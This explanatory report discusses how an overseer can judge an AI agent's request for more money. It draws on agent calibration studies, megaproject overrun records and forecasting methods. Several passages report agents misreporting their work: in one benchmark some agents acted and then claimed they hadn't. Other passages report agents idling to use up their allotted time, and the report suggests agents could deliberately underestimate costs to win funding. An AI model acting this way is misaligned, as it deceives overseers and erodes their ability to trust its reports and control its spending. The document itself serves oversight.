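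Looking for bugs reduced the overestimates by 13 to 15 points and raised the cost of each assessment from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad repairs, and a statistical correction based on actual outcomes worked better. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad repairs, which is what an overseer would want, but 100 tasks are too few to be confident in the difference.

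Agreement between models was weak evidence that a prediction was correct. Before the run, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. If one agent says the pipeline is worth another $4,000 and two other models agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

Agents were also overconfident in other tests. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of agent tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents working on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average, but predicted them more accurately when given more information.

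### Recognising when not to continue

An agent may also need to tell the overseer that it shouldn't continue. Researchers call it abstention when an agent refuses or asks for clarification instead of acting. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks for *AgentAbstain* (2026). One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records. A model passed a pair only if it carried out the sound task and abstained from the other, so a model that always acted would score zero.

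Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly on 81% of the sound tasks but abstained on only 59% of the flawed ones. Their pass rate was highest (67% of pairs) when the flawed task lacked a necessary tool and lowest (28%) when the evidence conflicted. An agent's report that it lacks a tool is therefore more reliable than most of its other judgements about whether to proceed.

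Some of the problems appeared only after the agent had started working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output and continued anyway, so more information would not have fixed these cases. In 2.6% of all the tests where the agent should have abstained, it took the action and then claimed that it hadn't, so an overseer should check the log of what the agent did as well as its final message.

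Liu and colleagues did not test agents on shortages of money or tokens, so an overseer can't use the scores to estimate how often an agent will admit that a budget is too small. But the scores are consistent with the late warnings in the replay experiments, where models kept predicting success despite having evidence of failure.

### What training improves

Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate its remaining budget in a simple version of Sokoban. Before training, its judgments about whether a run could finish were correct 25.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Training on examples with correct answers raised its accuracy to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had most of the ability and needed to learn how to express it.

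Predicting the remaining cost was much harder. Training on examples, followed by reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), raised the share of predicted ranges that included the true cost from 10.5% to 47%. Very wide ranges could include the true cost over 90% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by about 170%, so an overseer couldn't use them to set a budget.

The improvement depended heavily on the task. Models trained in one setting and tested in another kept only 17% to 36% of their score. When Lin and colleagues applied the same method to software repairs, the trained model was right only 29% of the time about whether the run could finish. None of its ranges included the true cost, compared with 78.5% in the warehouse.

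Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the same small model to predict whether a whole run would succeed. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. The trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to predict which coding runs to restart.

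Hathidara also compared the trained model's confidence with a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output. On recorded runs, the formula did as well as the model's confidence or better in two of three settings. The model's apparent self-knowledge probably comes partly from the tendency of long runs to fail, and an overseer can check a run's length without asking the agent.

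### Whether newer models do better

The four main studies of cost and success tested models released before the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Progress in those studies varied by company and test. Newer Claude Sonnet models predicted token use better in Bai and colleagues' tests. On Barkan and colleagues' short programming tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In the abstention tests, newer Claude and Gemini models correctly abstained more often, by 13 and 22 points respectively. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at abstaining.

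The most recent study, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 on 222 tasks from 18 existing tests. These agents mostly overestimated how long a task would take them, whereas agents in the token studies tended to underestimate how many tokens they would use. Newer models may be less optimistic, or models may judge time differently from tokens, perhaps because they have learned how long tasks take people. To find out, someone would have to ask the same models for both estimates. Until then, an overseer shouldn't assume that every estimate from an agent is too low.

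Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents to work for a set period. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Fable 5.1 in only 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When the researchers asked for 16 times as much time on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked about 12 times as long.

An agent that uses all its allotted time may not have needed it. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then stayed idle until the time was up. If an overseer grants four more hours and the agent uses all four, the overseer would have to look at what the agent did in that time to judge whether four was the right number.

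Recent models also still use many tokens on failed runs. In the robot-planning tests of *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, unsuccessful attempts used an average of about 591,000 tokens and successful ones about 116,000. Not all of the difference is waste, because hard tasks would take more tokens anyway. But failed attempts used between 55% and 94% of each model's tokens, so an earlier warning of failure could save many of them.

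### How an overseer can use the estimates

An agent's estimates of its own success have some value for ranking tasks. Kaddour and colleagues compared the estimates models gave before starting tasks they went on to solve with those for tasks they went on to fail. The solved task had the higher estimate 64% of the time for Claude, 62% for GPT and 53% for Gemini, while guessing would give 50%. If a company has ten requests from the same agent and can fund only three, using the agent's own ranking is a little better than choosing at random. The company shouldn't compare estimates from different models, because Gemini's estimate of 99% and Claude's of 64% corresponded to similar success rates.

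Warnings deserve more weight. On software repairs, the models in the replay experiment answered "impossible" at some point in 44 of 125 failed runs, about 35%, and gave no false alarms. If half of all runs fail and warnings are that reliable, a run with a warning is almost certain to fail, but a run without one still has a 39% chance of failing. A warning is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, but its absence is only weak evidence that the run is going well.

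An agent may not warn that it can't finish a task unless the overseer asks. Lin and colleagues offered "impossible" as an explicit answer at every turn they tested. An agent can't give that answer on a request form that only has space for how much more it needs. It would be better to ask whether the agent can still finish the task within a stated amount, and to start asking well before the budget runs out.

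Overseers need to lower the agent's stated chance of success considerably. If the pipeline agent were as overconfident as GPT-5.2-Codex was after its runs, its stated 80% chance would really be about 38%. With Gemini's record, it would be about 23%. Both are above the 10% needed to break even, but well below the 75% that the agent needs if the company has to choose between it and the human engineer.

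Even these discounts may be too small. They come from complete runs, but the pipeline agent has already used its whole budget without finishing. In AISI's tests, agents given extra tokens rarely completed software repairs that were still unsolved at the usual limit. The agents in the forecasting studies also had no funding to gain from a high estimate, so an agent that is asking for more funding may overstate its chances further.

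The amount is the least reliable part of the request. Doubling every estimate would correct only the average error. Even with the best correlation Bai and colleagues found, 0.39, and the best possible straight-line correction, the typical error would still be 92% as large as if the overseer ignored the agent and used the average cost of similar tasks. That average is a better starting point than the agent's $4,000. Forecasting software such as *TokenCast* (2026) can then update an estimate during the run without asking a model to predict its spending.

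## What do cost records of past projects add to the estimate?

An overseer who distrusts the agent's $4,000 estimate can start with what similar work has cost. Most companies have only short records of what AI agents spend. Records of construction and software projects go back much further, and researchers have used them to measure how far actual costs differed from the approved estimates.

### How much large projects overrun

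Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has assembled the biggest collection of cost records. It covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants, and goes back to 1910. According to Daniel Akst's *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of the 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, 91.5% of these projects went over budget, over schedule or both, and the average cost overrun was 62%.

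The 91.5% is a harsh way to count, because it includes projects that kept to their budget and finished late. The size of the overrun is more useful to an overseer, and it depends on the type of project. Flyvbjerg (2007), in *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects*, gave these figures for an earlier set of 258 transport projects, after removing inflation:

| Type of project | Number of projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
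|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |

For bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation, which measures how widely overruns vary around their average, is nearly twice the average overrun, so the average is a poor guide to any one project. Overruns also stayed about the same over the 70 years of data, which suggests that planners learned little from earlier overruns.

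Some projects overrun by far more than these averages. Akst quotes a finding that 18% of IT projects overran by more than 50%, and that the average overrun in that group was 447%. Those projects add about 80 percentage points to the average for all IT projects. An overseer who gave every project 80% extra would give most of them more than they needed and the worst ones far too little.

IT projects that overrun by more than 50% end up costing 5.47 times their budget on average, which gives a rough idea of how fat the tails of real cost distributions are. If the pipeline behaves like these projects and is still unfinished after spending $15,000 on a $10,000 budget, its expected total cost is $54,700. Finishing it would then cost another $39,700 on average, for a result worth $40,000.

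If costs above that point follow a Pareto distribution, the tail index *a* satisfies 1.5*a*/(*a* − 1) = 5.47, so *a* is about 1.4, a slightly fatter tail than the 1.5 assumed for the pipeline earlier. The next $4,000 would still have about a 28% chance of finishing the job, well above the 10% break-even. The 1.4 is only a rough guide, because a few extreme overruns can dominate an average like 447% and most agent tasks are tiny compared with the projects in the database.

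### The dispute over baselines and causes

In 2018, Peter Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the findings on transport projects "fake news" and myths. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quoted and answered them at length. Its 14 authors had all published work based on the data, theories and methods under attack, so it is a defence rather than a neutral review.

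Part of the argument is about the baseline, the approved estimate against which cost growth is measured. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget when the decision to build was made. The critics prefer the budget when contracts were signed, which comes later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the contract budget is right for judging a contractor, while the earlier budget shows whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost.

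An overseer should measure an agent's spending against its first request, because the overseer is in the same position as the people who approve a project. Suppose an agent asks for $4,000 three times and finishes the task on the third. The task cost $12,000, three times the first request, even though the agent's last request was exactly right. A company that only compares spending with the latest approval will therefore conclude that its agents estimate well.

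Overruns also appear when costs are measured from a later baseline. Love's own 2012 study of 58 Australian transport projects measured costs from the contract, and 55 of them overran. The critics also cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found overruns in only 34% of 542 projects in a consultancy's database. But the institute assumed no early overrun for the 68% of projects without early cost data, and it removed 56 of the largest overruns as outliers. In a separate set of 51 projects for which it gathered the data itself, 65% overran, by an average of 52%.

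The other disagreement is about why projects cost more than estimated. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote them, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes in scope (the work a project includes) and the complexity of the decisions involved. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes raise costs, but argue that the root cause is bias in the estimate, because planners know such changes happen and keep allowing too little for them. Much of this disagreement is about which step in a series of causes to call the root cause. An overseer who only wants to know how much to add to an estimate needs the same correction either way.

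Flyvbjerg and colleagues' best evidence for bias is that most of the errors are underestimates. They argue that honest mistakes would produce overestimates about as often, and they reject that pattern with a *p*-value below 0.001. This rules out purely random error, but it doesn't show that the estimators were biased, because choosing projects by their estimates can produce overruns even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose two tasks each really cost $5,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be $4,000 or $6,000, so neither estimator is biased. An overseer who funds whichever task looks cheaper will approve an average estimate of $4,500 and pay $5,000. In a 2007 lecture, Flyvbjerg described a similar effect, the "survival of the unfittest", in which the projects that look best on paper win approval.

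There is also evidence that some planners underestimate costs deliberately. The transport researcher Martin Wachs interviewed an American planner who admitted to repeatedly lowering cost figures and raising passenger figures for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. A British planner told Flyvbjerg's team that planners often know the real costs but also know that "high costs reduce the chances of national funding". These interviews establish that deliberate underestimation happens, but not how common it is. Flyvbjerg thinks optimism explains more of the error when political pressure is low, and misrepresentation explains more when it is high.

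The cause of underestimates matters once the overseer starts correcting for them. A standard correction keeps working on an honest optimist, who will go on making the same error, but someone who underestimates on purpose can respond to a known correction by asking for even less. The agents in the forecasting studies underestimated their costs with no funding to gain, which looks more like optimism. An agent that has learned which requests succeed could underestimate on purpose.

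### What the database leaves out

Outsiders can't easily settle these arguments because the database isn't freely accessible, as Välilä (2024) points out in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that the organisations supplying the data often insist on confidentiality.

Välilä, an economist at University College London and the European Investment Bank, accepts that the forecast errors are large and systematic but objects to the conclusion that the projects probably wasted money. The database records construction costs and first-year demand, but not what that demand was worth or what the finished project cost to run, so nobody can use it to calculate whether a project was a good investment.

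To test whether forecasting errors would make a project's costs exceed its benefits, Välilä simulated an average project from a sample of 1,603. It cost 43% more than forecast and had 17% less demand. He assumed a 25-year life, expected first-year benefits of 10% to 50% of construction costs, and a discount rate of 4% to 10%. The project's benefits still exceeded its costs in 87.5% of 1,000 simulations. For rapid bus lines, the worst type, the figure was 51%, although the sample contained only six of them.

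The 87.5% depends heavily on the assumed benefits. Välilä acknowledges that large infrastructure projects may well have first-year benefits below 10% of their cost, and in that range the average project tends to lose money. But the simulation supports his narrower point that a large overrun doesn't prove a project was a mistake. If finishing the pipeline adds $40,000, a $4,000 request that ends up costing $8,000 is still a very good purchase.

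A more important omission for agents is abandoned projects. The database measures actual cost at completion, so a project abandoned halfway has no final cost to compare with the estimate. Records of this kind show how much finished projects cost, but not how often projects are finished.

### How reference-class forecasting works

Flyvbjerg's remedy builds on work published in 1979 by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People usually estimate a project from the inside, by adding up the cost of each step, and they tend to leave out whatever they can't foresee. The alternative is to take the outside view, which means setting the details aside and looking at how similar projects turned out, since those results already include the effects of problems nobody foresaw.

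Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of finished and comparable projects whose actual costs are known.
2. For each project, divide the actual cost by the estimate, and put the ratios in order.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable. If the acceptable risk is 20%, find the ratio that 80% of the projects stayed within.
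4. Multiply the new estimate by that ratio.

In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used this method to calculate standard additions, called uplifts, for Britain's Department for Transport. For a 50% chance of staying within budget, planners had to add 40% to a rail estimate and 15% to a road estimate. For an 80% chance, they had to add 57% for rail and 32% for road. A rail scheme estimated at £100 million would therefore need a budget of £157 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it.

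Flyvbjerg and colleagues maintain that the method produces better results than conventional estimating, but his own team developed it. Figures in his 2007 lecture allow a very small check. Three Dutch projects overran by 44.9%, 27.2% and 2.7%, an average of 24.9%, while a benchmark of comparable projects overran by an average of 33.9%. If the planners had added 33.9% to each estimate, the average error would have fallen from about 25 percentage points to about 16. The error would have shrunk on two projects and grown much larger on the third, a freight line that came in almost on budget. Three projects are too few to prove much, and one was not quite finished, but the method should perform roughly this way, correcting the average while leaving large errors in individual cases.

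The usual objection is that somebody has to choose the reference class. A narrow class may contain only a few projects, and a broad one may include many that have little in common with the new one. Someone who wants a low estimate can look for a class that produces one. The method also applies the same uplift to careful and careless estimates, so a planner who has already allowed for problems will get a budget that allows for them twice.

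A larger budget can also raise costs, because people who know the money is available may find ways to spend it. Agents may do this too, as the idle time in some of GPT-6 Astra's runs suggests. An overseer can avoid the problem by giving the agent only the amount it asked for and holding the extra money in reserve.

### Applying the method to an agent's request

Suppose the company has a record of 20 earlier requests from the agent, all for tasks it eventually finished. For each request, the company divides the actual cost of finishing the task by the amount the agent first asked for. From lowest to highest, the ratios are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4, 4.5, 7 and 12.

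The median ratio is 1.6, and 80% of the requests had a ratio of 3 or less. The overseer should therefore treat the $4,000 request as a request for $6,400 to have an even chance of covering the cost, or $12,000 to have an 80% chance. The human engineer from the earlier example would also charge $12,000 and has a 95% chance of finishing, so the agent is no longer cheaper if the company needs to be reasonably sure of the cost.

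To calculate expected gain, the right ratio to use is the average, which here is 2.6 and gives an estimate of about $10,400. A few very expensive tasks raise the average above the median and make it unstable. Without the task that cost 12 times its request, the average would be 2.1, or about $8,400. Twenty records also give only a rough estimate of the 80th percentile. By a standard calculation, its 90% confidence interval runs from the 13th ratio in the list to the 19th, or from 2 to 7, so the $12,000 could reasonably be anything from $8,000 to $28,000.

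These numbers are still more informative than the agent's $4,000, which would have been enough for only three of the 20 tasks.

The record contains only finished tasks. Suppose the company also abandoned ten tasks on which the agent had asked for more money, and that those would have needed more than any of the finished ones. Across all 30 tasks, the median rises to 2.8, so an even chance of finishing now requires $11,200. No amount in the record gives an 80% chance, because the agent finished only two thirds of the tasks. An overseer who leaves out the abandoned tasks would greatly underestimate the agent's costs.

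The choice of class matters as much here as it does for railways. The ratios should come from requests for extensions, since a task that has already used up its budget is probably harder than average. They should also come from the same kind of work and the same model. The last condition is hard to meet because a company may replace its AI model every few months, and a record from the old model may not fit the new one. Transport overruns, by contrast, stayed about the same for 70 years. Providers also change their prices, so the company should record costs in tokens as well as dollars.

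### Updating the forecast during a run

A reference class treats every request of the same kind alike, but a forecasting program can also use what has happened in the run so far. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues tested this with *TokenCast*, which they trained and evaluated on 11,712 recorded runs by six models. The runs covered software repairs, searches, knowledge questions and long documents. The program learns from past runs how many more calls to expect and how much each step will add to the history, without asking a language model for an estimate.

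The agents also gave a range that was meant to include the final token count 90% of the time. Before the run, their ranges included it only about half the time (52.7%). The program's ranges included it 82.0% of the time, still short of 90%, and were more than twice as wide. The agents' ranges for the whole task included the final count 77.0% of the time when given after each call, and the program's did so 91.2% of the time.

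Before a run began, the program's forecasts were no better than those of the best alternative. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with the agents' own predictions and three other methods, using whichever had done best for each combination of model and task type. At the start, the program's average error was 2.2% larger than the best alternative's, and its error was larger in 15 of 24 combinations. Once the run was under way and the program could update its forecast for the task after each call, its error was 27.8% smaller on average and was not larger in any combination. This is a demanding comparison, since nobody would know in advance which alternative would do best. But it suggests that an elaborate forecast before the run adds little, and that the useful information becomes available during the run.

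The study also tested the simplest reference-class forecast, the median cost of past runs by the same model on the same kind of task. On software repairs, GPT-5.4's predictions of its own costs had errors only 6% smaller than the median's, averaged over forecasts for whole tasks and single calls. Qwen3.8-27B's errors were 18% smaller. A company with a record of past runs can therefore get most of the accuracy of the agent's estimate without asking for one.

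After a call finished, the program based its forecast mostly on how much text the agent had just read, how many items were left in its plan, and how many calls it had made without progress. In one repair, the forecast rose when a test failed and fell when a workaround passed. An overseer could check the same signs by hand before deciding on a request.

Records from other kinds of work are a poor substitute for records of the same kind. When Ouyang and colleagues applied the program to a new type of task without any examples of it, the error in the program's predictions during the run was 47% larger than in the agents' own. After the program learned from 20 tasks of the new type, its error was 15% smaller than the agents'. A company with 20 records of the same kind of task may therefore be able to improve on the agent's prediction, at least if it starts with a program that has already learned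 from thousands of other runs.

Ouyang and colleagues also replayed 288 software runs under different budgets. Stopping runs based on the program's forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than stopping them at a fixed limit, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The replay counted those runs as complete whether or not the agent had solved the task, so the result doesn't show that the company would get the same number of working repairs for less money.

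### Checking whether estimates keep rising

Both methods need finished tasks with known costs. An overseer can check for bias earlier with a revision test of how estimates change. If an estimate is the average final cost given everything known so far, it already includes any predictable increase. Individual updates may raise or lower it, but over many updates, estimates should not rise on average.

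For example, an agent might think that a task has a 75% chance of costing $10,000 and a 25% chance of costing $30,000, which gives an average of $15,000. When the agent learns which cost applies, its estimate has a 75% chance of falling by $5,000 and a 25% chance of rising by $15,000, so the expected change is zero. One large rise therefore doesn't prove that the estimate was biased, but a long series of small rises is a reason to suspect it.

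To check whether estimates are biased, the overseer has to include runs that finished. In the earlier exponential example, the average cost is $10,000. After $4,000, about a third of the runs have finished, at an average cost of about $1,900, and the correct estimate for each remaining run is now $14,000 in total. The average over all the runs is still $10,000, so the estimates are unbiased, but an overseer who sees only the requests for more money would see every estimate rise.

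The test also assumes that the agent estimates the average cost. If it estimates the most likely cost instead, and a few projects cost far more than the rest, its estimates will rise on average even when it identifies the most likely cost correctly.

#### Forty billion pounds, then eighty

High Speed Two (HS2), the railway that Britain is building between London and Birmingham, is an example of a failing series of estimates. Its estimates need careful comparison because officials have changed both the route and the price level. The first estimate for the full network, which was to reach Manchester and Leeds, was £37.5 billion in 2009 prices. The Press and Journal converted this and later estimates to a common price level, at which they rose from £56.9 billion to £70.4 billion in 2013, £73.2 billion in 2015, and between £88 billion and £119 billion in 2020.

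Some of the first increase came from adding an item that the estimate had left out. According to the Institute for Government's *HS2*, costs rose by £12.6 billion in cash terms between 2011 and 2013, of which £7.5 billion was for trains that nobody had costed before. A falling estimate can also be too optimistic. The institute records a fall between 2015 and 2017, when HS2 Ltd, the company building the railway, assumed savings that it then failed to find.

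The government later cancelled everything beyond Birmingham. For the remaining section, officials have given these estimates, all in 2019 prices:

| Year | Estimated cost, London to Birmingham |
|---|---|
| 2020 | £35 billion to £45 billion |
| 2024 | £45 billion to £54 billion (government), £49 billion to £57 billion (HS2 Ltd) |
| 2026 | £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion |

The middle row comes from the National Audit Office's *HS2 update following cancellation of Phase 2* (2024), and the other two come from its *High Speed Two reset* (2026). Each government range starts at or above the top of the one before. The latest range is £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion at current prices. Parliament was still using the upper figure in September, when it announced a Public Accounts Committee hearing on *Delivering HS2 and Euston*.

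One project, especially one famous for its overruns, can't establish that official estimates are biased in general, but this one does show how far a reference class can fall short. Adding the 57% uplift for rail to the 2020 range would have given £55 billion to £71 billion, and even the top of that range is slightly below the bottom of the latest one. An uplift that gives an 80% chance of staying within budget should fail one time in five, as it would have here.

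The breakdown of the increase is relevant to the dispute over causes. HS2 Ltd compared its 2020 budget of £44.6 billion with the £93.2 billion it is now aiming for, and attributed 34% of the difference to inflation, 32% to underestimation, 23% to inefficient work and 11% to changes in scope. It defines scope changes as necessary work that was missing from the original plan, which Flyvbjerg would count as underestimation. The National Audit Office did not audit these calculations, and a company explaining its own overrun has reasons to prefer some causes to others.

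The £93.2 billion is a target, and the revision test doesn't apply to targets. In the *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* of May 2026, the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, called it an ambition, deliberately set it in the lower half of the range, and acknowledged that HS2 Ltd might report a higher figure later. An agent's $4,000 may also be a target, so the overseer should ask whether it is what the agent hopes to need or what it expects to need.

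Alexander also told Parliament that the railway was about as many years from completion as it had been when construction started in 2020, and that finishing it would probably cost as much again as the government had already spent. The government had spent £44.2 billion by the end of March. The original budget was nearly gone, and the remaining cost was about as large as the original estimate for the whole section.

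The government decided to continue. It calculated benefits of 1.5 to 6.4 times the remaining cost, leaving out past spending and counting the expense of cancelling, according to the National Audit Office. Had officials known the current costs in 2020, the ratio would have been 0.3 to 0.4, which the government classes as poor value for money. Both calculations can be correct, because a project that the government should have refused at the start became worth finishing once earlier approvals had funded half of it and made stopping expensive. Incremental capture can work this way even when the overseer handles sunk costs properly.

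#### Using the test on agents

With agents, an overseer can run the test quickly and on many tasks. At fixed points in every run, the company adds the money spent so far to the agent's estimate of what it still needs, and records the total. When a run finishes, its actual cost becomes the last entry. The company then averages the change from one entry to the next across all runs. Leaving out the runs it stopped would again remove the most expensive tasks. The simplest solution is to let a small random sample of those runs continue.

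If the estimated total rises by 10% on average at each update, and a run usually has three updates left, the overseer should multiply the agent's current total, including money already spent, by about 1.33. The pipeline agent has spent $10,000 and asked for $4,000 more, so its total of $14,000 becomes about $18,600. Since the $10,000 is already spent, the whole increase falls on the remaining cost, which rises from $4,000 to about $8,600. Late in a run, a modest error in the total can mean that the remaining cost is more than double the amount requested.

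## How far should the promised value be believed?

The pipeline agent promises $40,000 in savings. The overseer should expect less, even if the agent is honest and its estimates are right on average, because choosing tasks by their promised value favours those whose value was overestimated. Choosing them by their estimated cost likewise favours those whose cost was underestimated.

### Why honest promises come out too high

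Suppose ten agents each propose a task, and every task is worth $20,000. The agents' estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $15,000. If the overseer funds the task with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about $43,000 even though no agent exaggerated, and the company will still get $20,000.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the options are equally good, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average excess rises to about 1.5 standard deviations with ten options and about 2 with 30. An overseer who collects more proposals should therefore trust the highest estimate less.

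The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option then often has the highest estimate. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that with three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations and belongs to the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

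The same thing can happen when the overseer sees only one request, because the agent might have considered ten ways to speed up the pipeline and proposed the one with the highest estimated savings. An overseer who approves every request that promises more than some minimum will also approve too many requests whose value is overestimated, even if they arrive months apart.

### Correcting the claim

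Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the claim with what the overseer would have expected before reading it. That earlier expectation is called the prior, and it can come from the results of past tasks. The corrected value is

prior mean + *w* × (claim − prior mean),

where *w* = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance). The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If past results vary a lot and claims are accurate, *w* is close to 1 and the claim stands almost unchanged. If claims are much less accurate than that, *w* is close to 0 and the overseer should mostly ignore them.

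Suppose the agent's past tasks were worth $15,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the errors in its claims have a standard deviation of $15,000. In thousands of dollars, *w* is 100/(100 + 225), or about 0.31. The $40,000 claim is $25,000 above the prior mean, and the overseer should believe 31% of that difference, which gives a corrected value of about $22,700.

With that value, the break-even chance for a $4,000 request rises from 10% to 18%. If finishing really costs the $10,400 estimated from the company's record, the break-even chance is 46%. An agent as overconfident as GPT-5.2-Codex would no longer reach that, since its claim of 80% would mean an actual chance of about 38%. But the agent now needs a 60% chance of success, rather than 75%, to be a better choice than the human engineer, because it's worth paying less for certainty when the result is less valuable.

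The correction can also change which request looks best. Suppose a second agent with the same prior promises $30,000, but its errors have a standard deviation of $5,000. Its *w* is 0.8 and its corrected value is $27,000, so the overseer should prefer its request to that of the agent that promised $40,000.

Discounting every claim by the same percentage would be a poor substitute. The pipeline claim is discounted by 43%, but a claim of $15,000 from the same agent would need no discount because it matches what the overseer already expected.

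The formula assumes that the agent's errors average out to zero. If its claims are usually $10,000 too high, the overseer should subtract that first, which lowers the pipeline's estimated value to about $19,600. A company with enough records can estimate both corrections at once by plotting what past tasks delivered against what the agent claimed and fitting a straight line, whose slope is *w*. The slope is still right if the company approved those tasks because of their high claims, but there will be little evidence about low claims. A task unlike any in the record is harder to judge because the prior is then mostly a guess.

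### How the promised benefits of public projects turned out

The largest record of promised benefits comes from public works. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, studied 2,062 projects, 786 of which had data on benefits. They usually measured benefits by first-year use, such as the number of passengers on a new railway.

| Type of project | Projects with benefit data | Average benefit, as a share of the forecast |
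|---|---|---|
| Rapid bus lines | 4 | 42% |
| Rail | 74 | 66% |
| Tunnels | 23 | 81% |
| Dams | 84 | 89% |
| Power plants | 23 | 94% |
| Bridges | 26 | 96% |
| Roads | 532 | 96% |
| Buildings | 20 | 99% |

The average over all the projects was 94%, so benefit forecasts were much better than cost forecasts. Välilä's simulation, which produced the 17% shortfall, gives every project type equal weight, so four bus lines count as much as 532 roads.

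Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that planners overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. Their own averages give a smaller figure for roads, the largest group, which delivered 96% of the forecast benefit at 124% of the forecast cost. The forecast ratio was therefore about 29% too high for roads and about 112% too high for rail. They acknowledge that some of this bias may again be the optimizer's curse, because the records cover only projects that won approval.

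Road forecasts may be more accurate than rail forecasts because planners can count the traffic on existing roads, while a new railway depends on people changing how they travel. An agent's promise to cut a bill the company already pays is more like a road forecast, while a promise of revenue from a new product is more like a rail forecast. If that revenue fell short by the same proportion as rail traffic does on average, a promised $40,000 would turn out to be $26,400.

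People who defend a disappointing project often say that the benefits will come later, or that the forecast left some out. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that projects with a poor first year tended to stay below their forecasts. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it carried 45% of the train passengers forecast for its opening year, and after 20 years it still hadn't caught up. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) cites a review of transport research which found that benefits left out of forecasts, such as regional growth, typically add 10% to 20% when they exist at all. An overseer could reasonably treat an agent's vaguer promises, such as cleaner code or easier maintenance, as a similarly small addition.

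### The case for underestimating difficulty

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967) that a falsely optimistic plan can be a good thing. He describes a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, that was built to use local bamboo. After the mill had run for several years, the bamboo that supplied about 85% of its raw material flowered and died, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages elsewhere, cut other timber, and began looking for faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought that planners who had foreseen such trouble would probably never have started.

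He argued that people can't count on their creativity in advance, so they underestimate how well they will solve problems. If they also saw every difficulty clearly, they would turn down tasks they could manage. Underestimating the difficulties by a similar amount cancels the first error, as though a hiding hand had concealed them. By this reasoning, an agent that asks for $4,000 when it needs $10,000 might be helping the company.

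Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, tested the idea on the 2,062 projects and found that benefits beat the forecast by more than costs did in only about a fifth of them. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45% more than planned but delivered 90% more benefit. Hirschman had presented such outcomes as typical based on 11 cases, including the paper mill, which later failed.

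The economist's defenders disputed the test. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called it a straw man. He had also asked World Bank supervisors about 161 projects, and by their answers the hiding hand was four times as common as cost overruns combined with benefit shortfalls. Flyvbjerg replied with a strong objection to the survey, that the supervisors were rating projects from memory, on a seven-point scale where four of the seven points counted as success.

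Flyvbjerg's test is stricter than an overseer needs, because it compares percentages. Suppose a project should cost $100 million and bring in $200 million. If it costs 45% more, it needs only 22.5% more benefit to leave the same net gain. Even with no extra benefit, it could still be worth building.

The bigger difficulty in applying Hirschman's idea to AI agents is that it depends on people underestimating their own abilities, whereas agents overestimated theirs in most of the forecasting studies. Hiding the difficulties would then make an overseer overestimate the chance of success even more. An overseer who wants to back more ambitious work can instead openly accept a lower chance of success.

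### Why an AI agent might overstate

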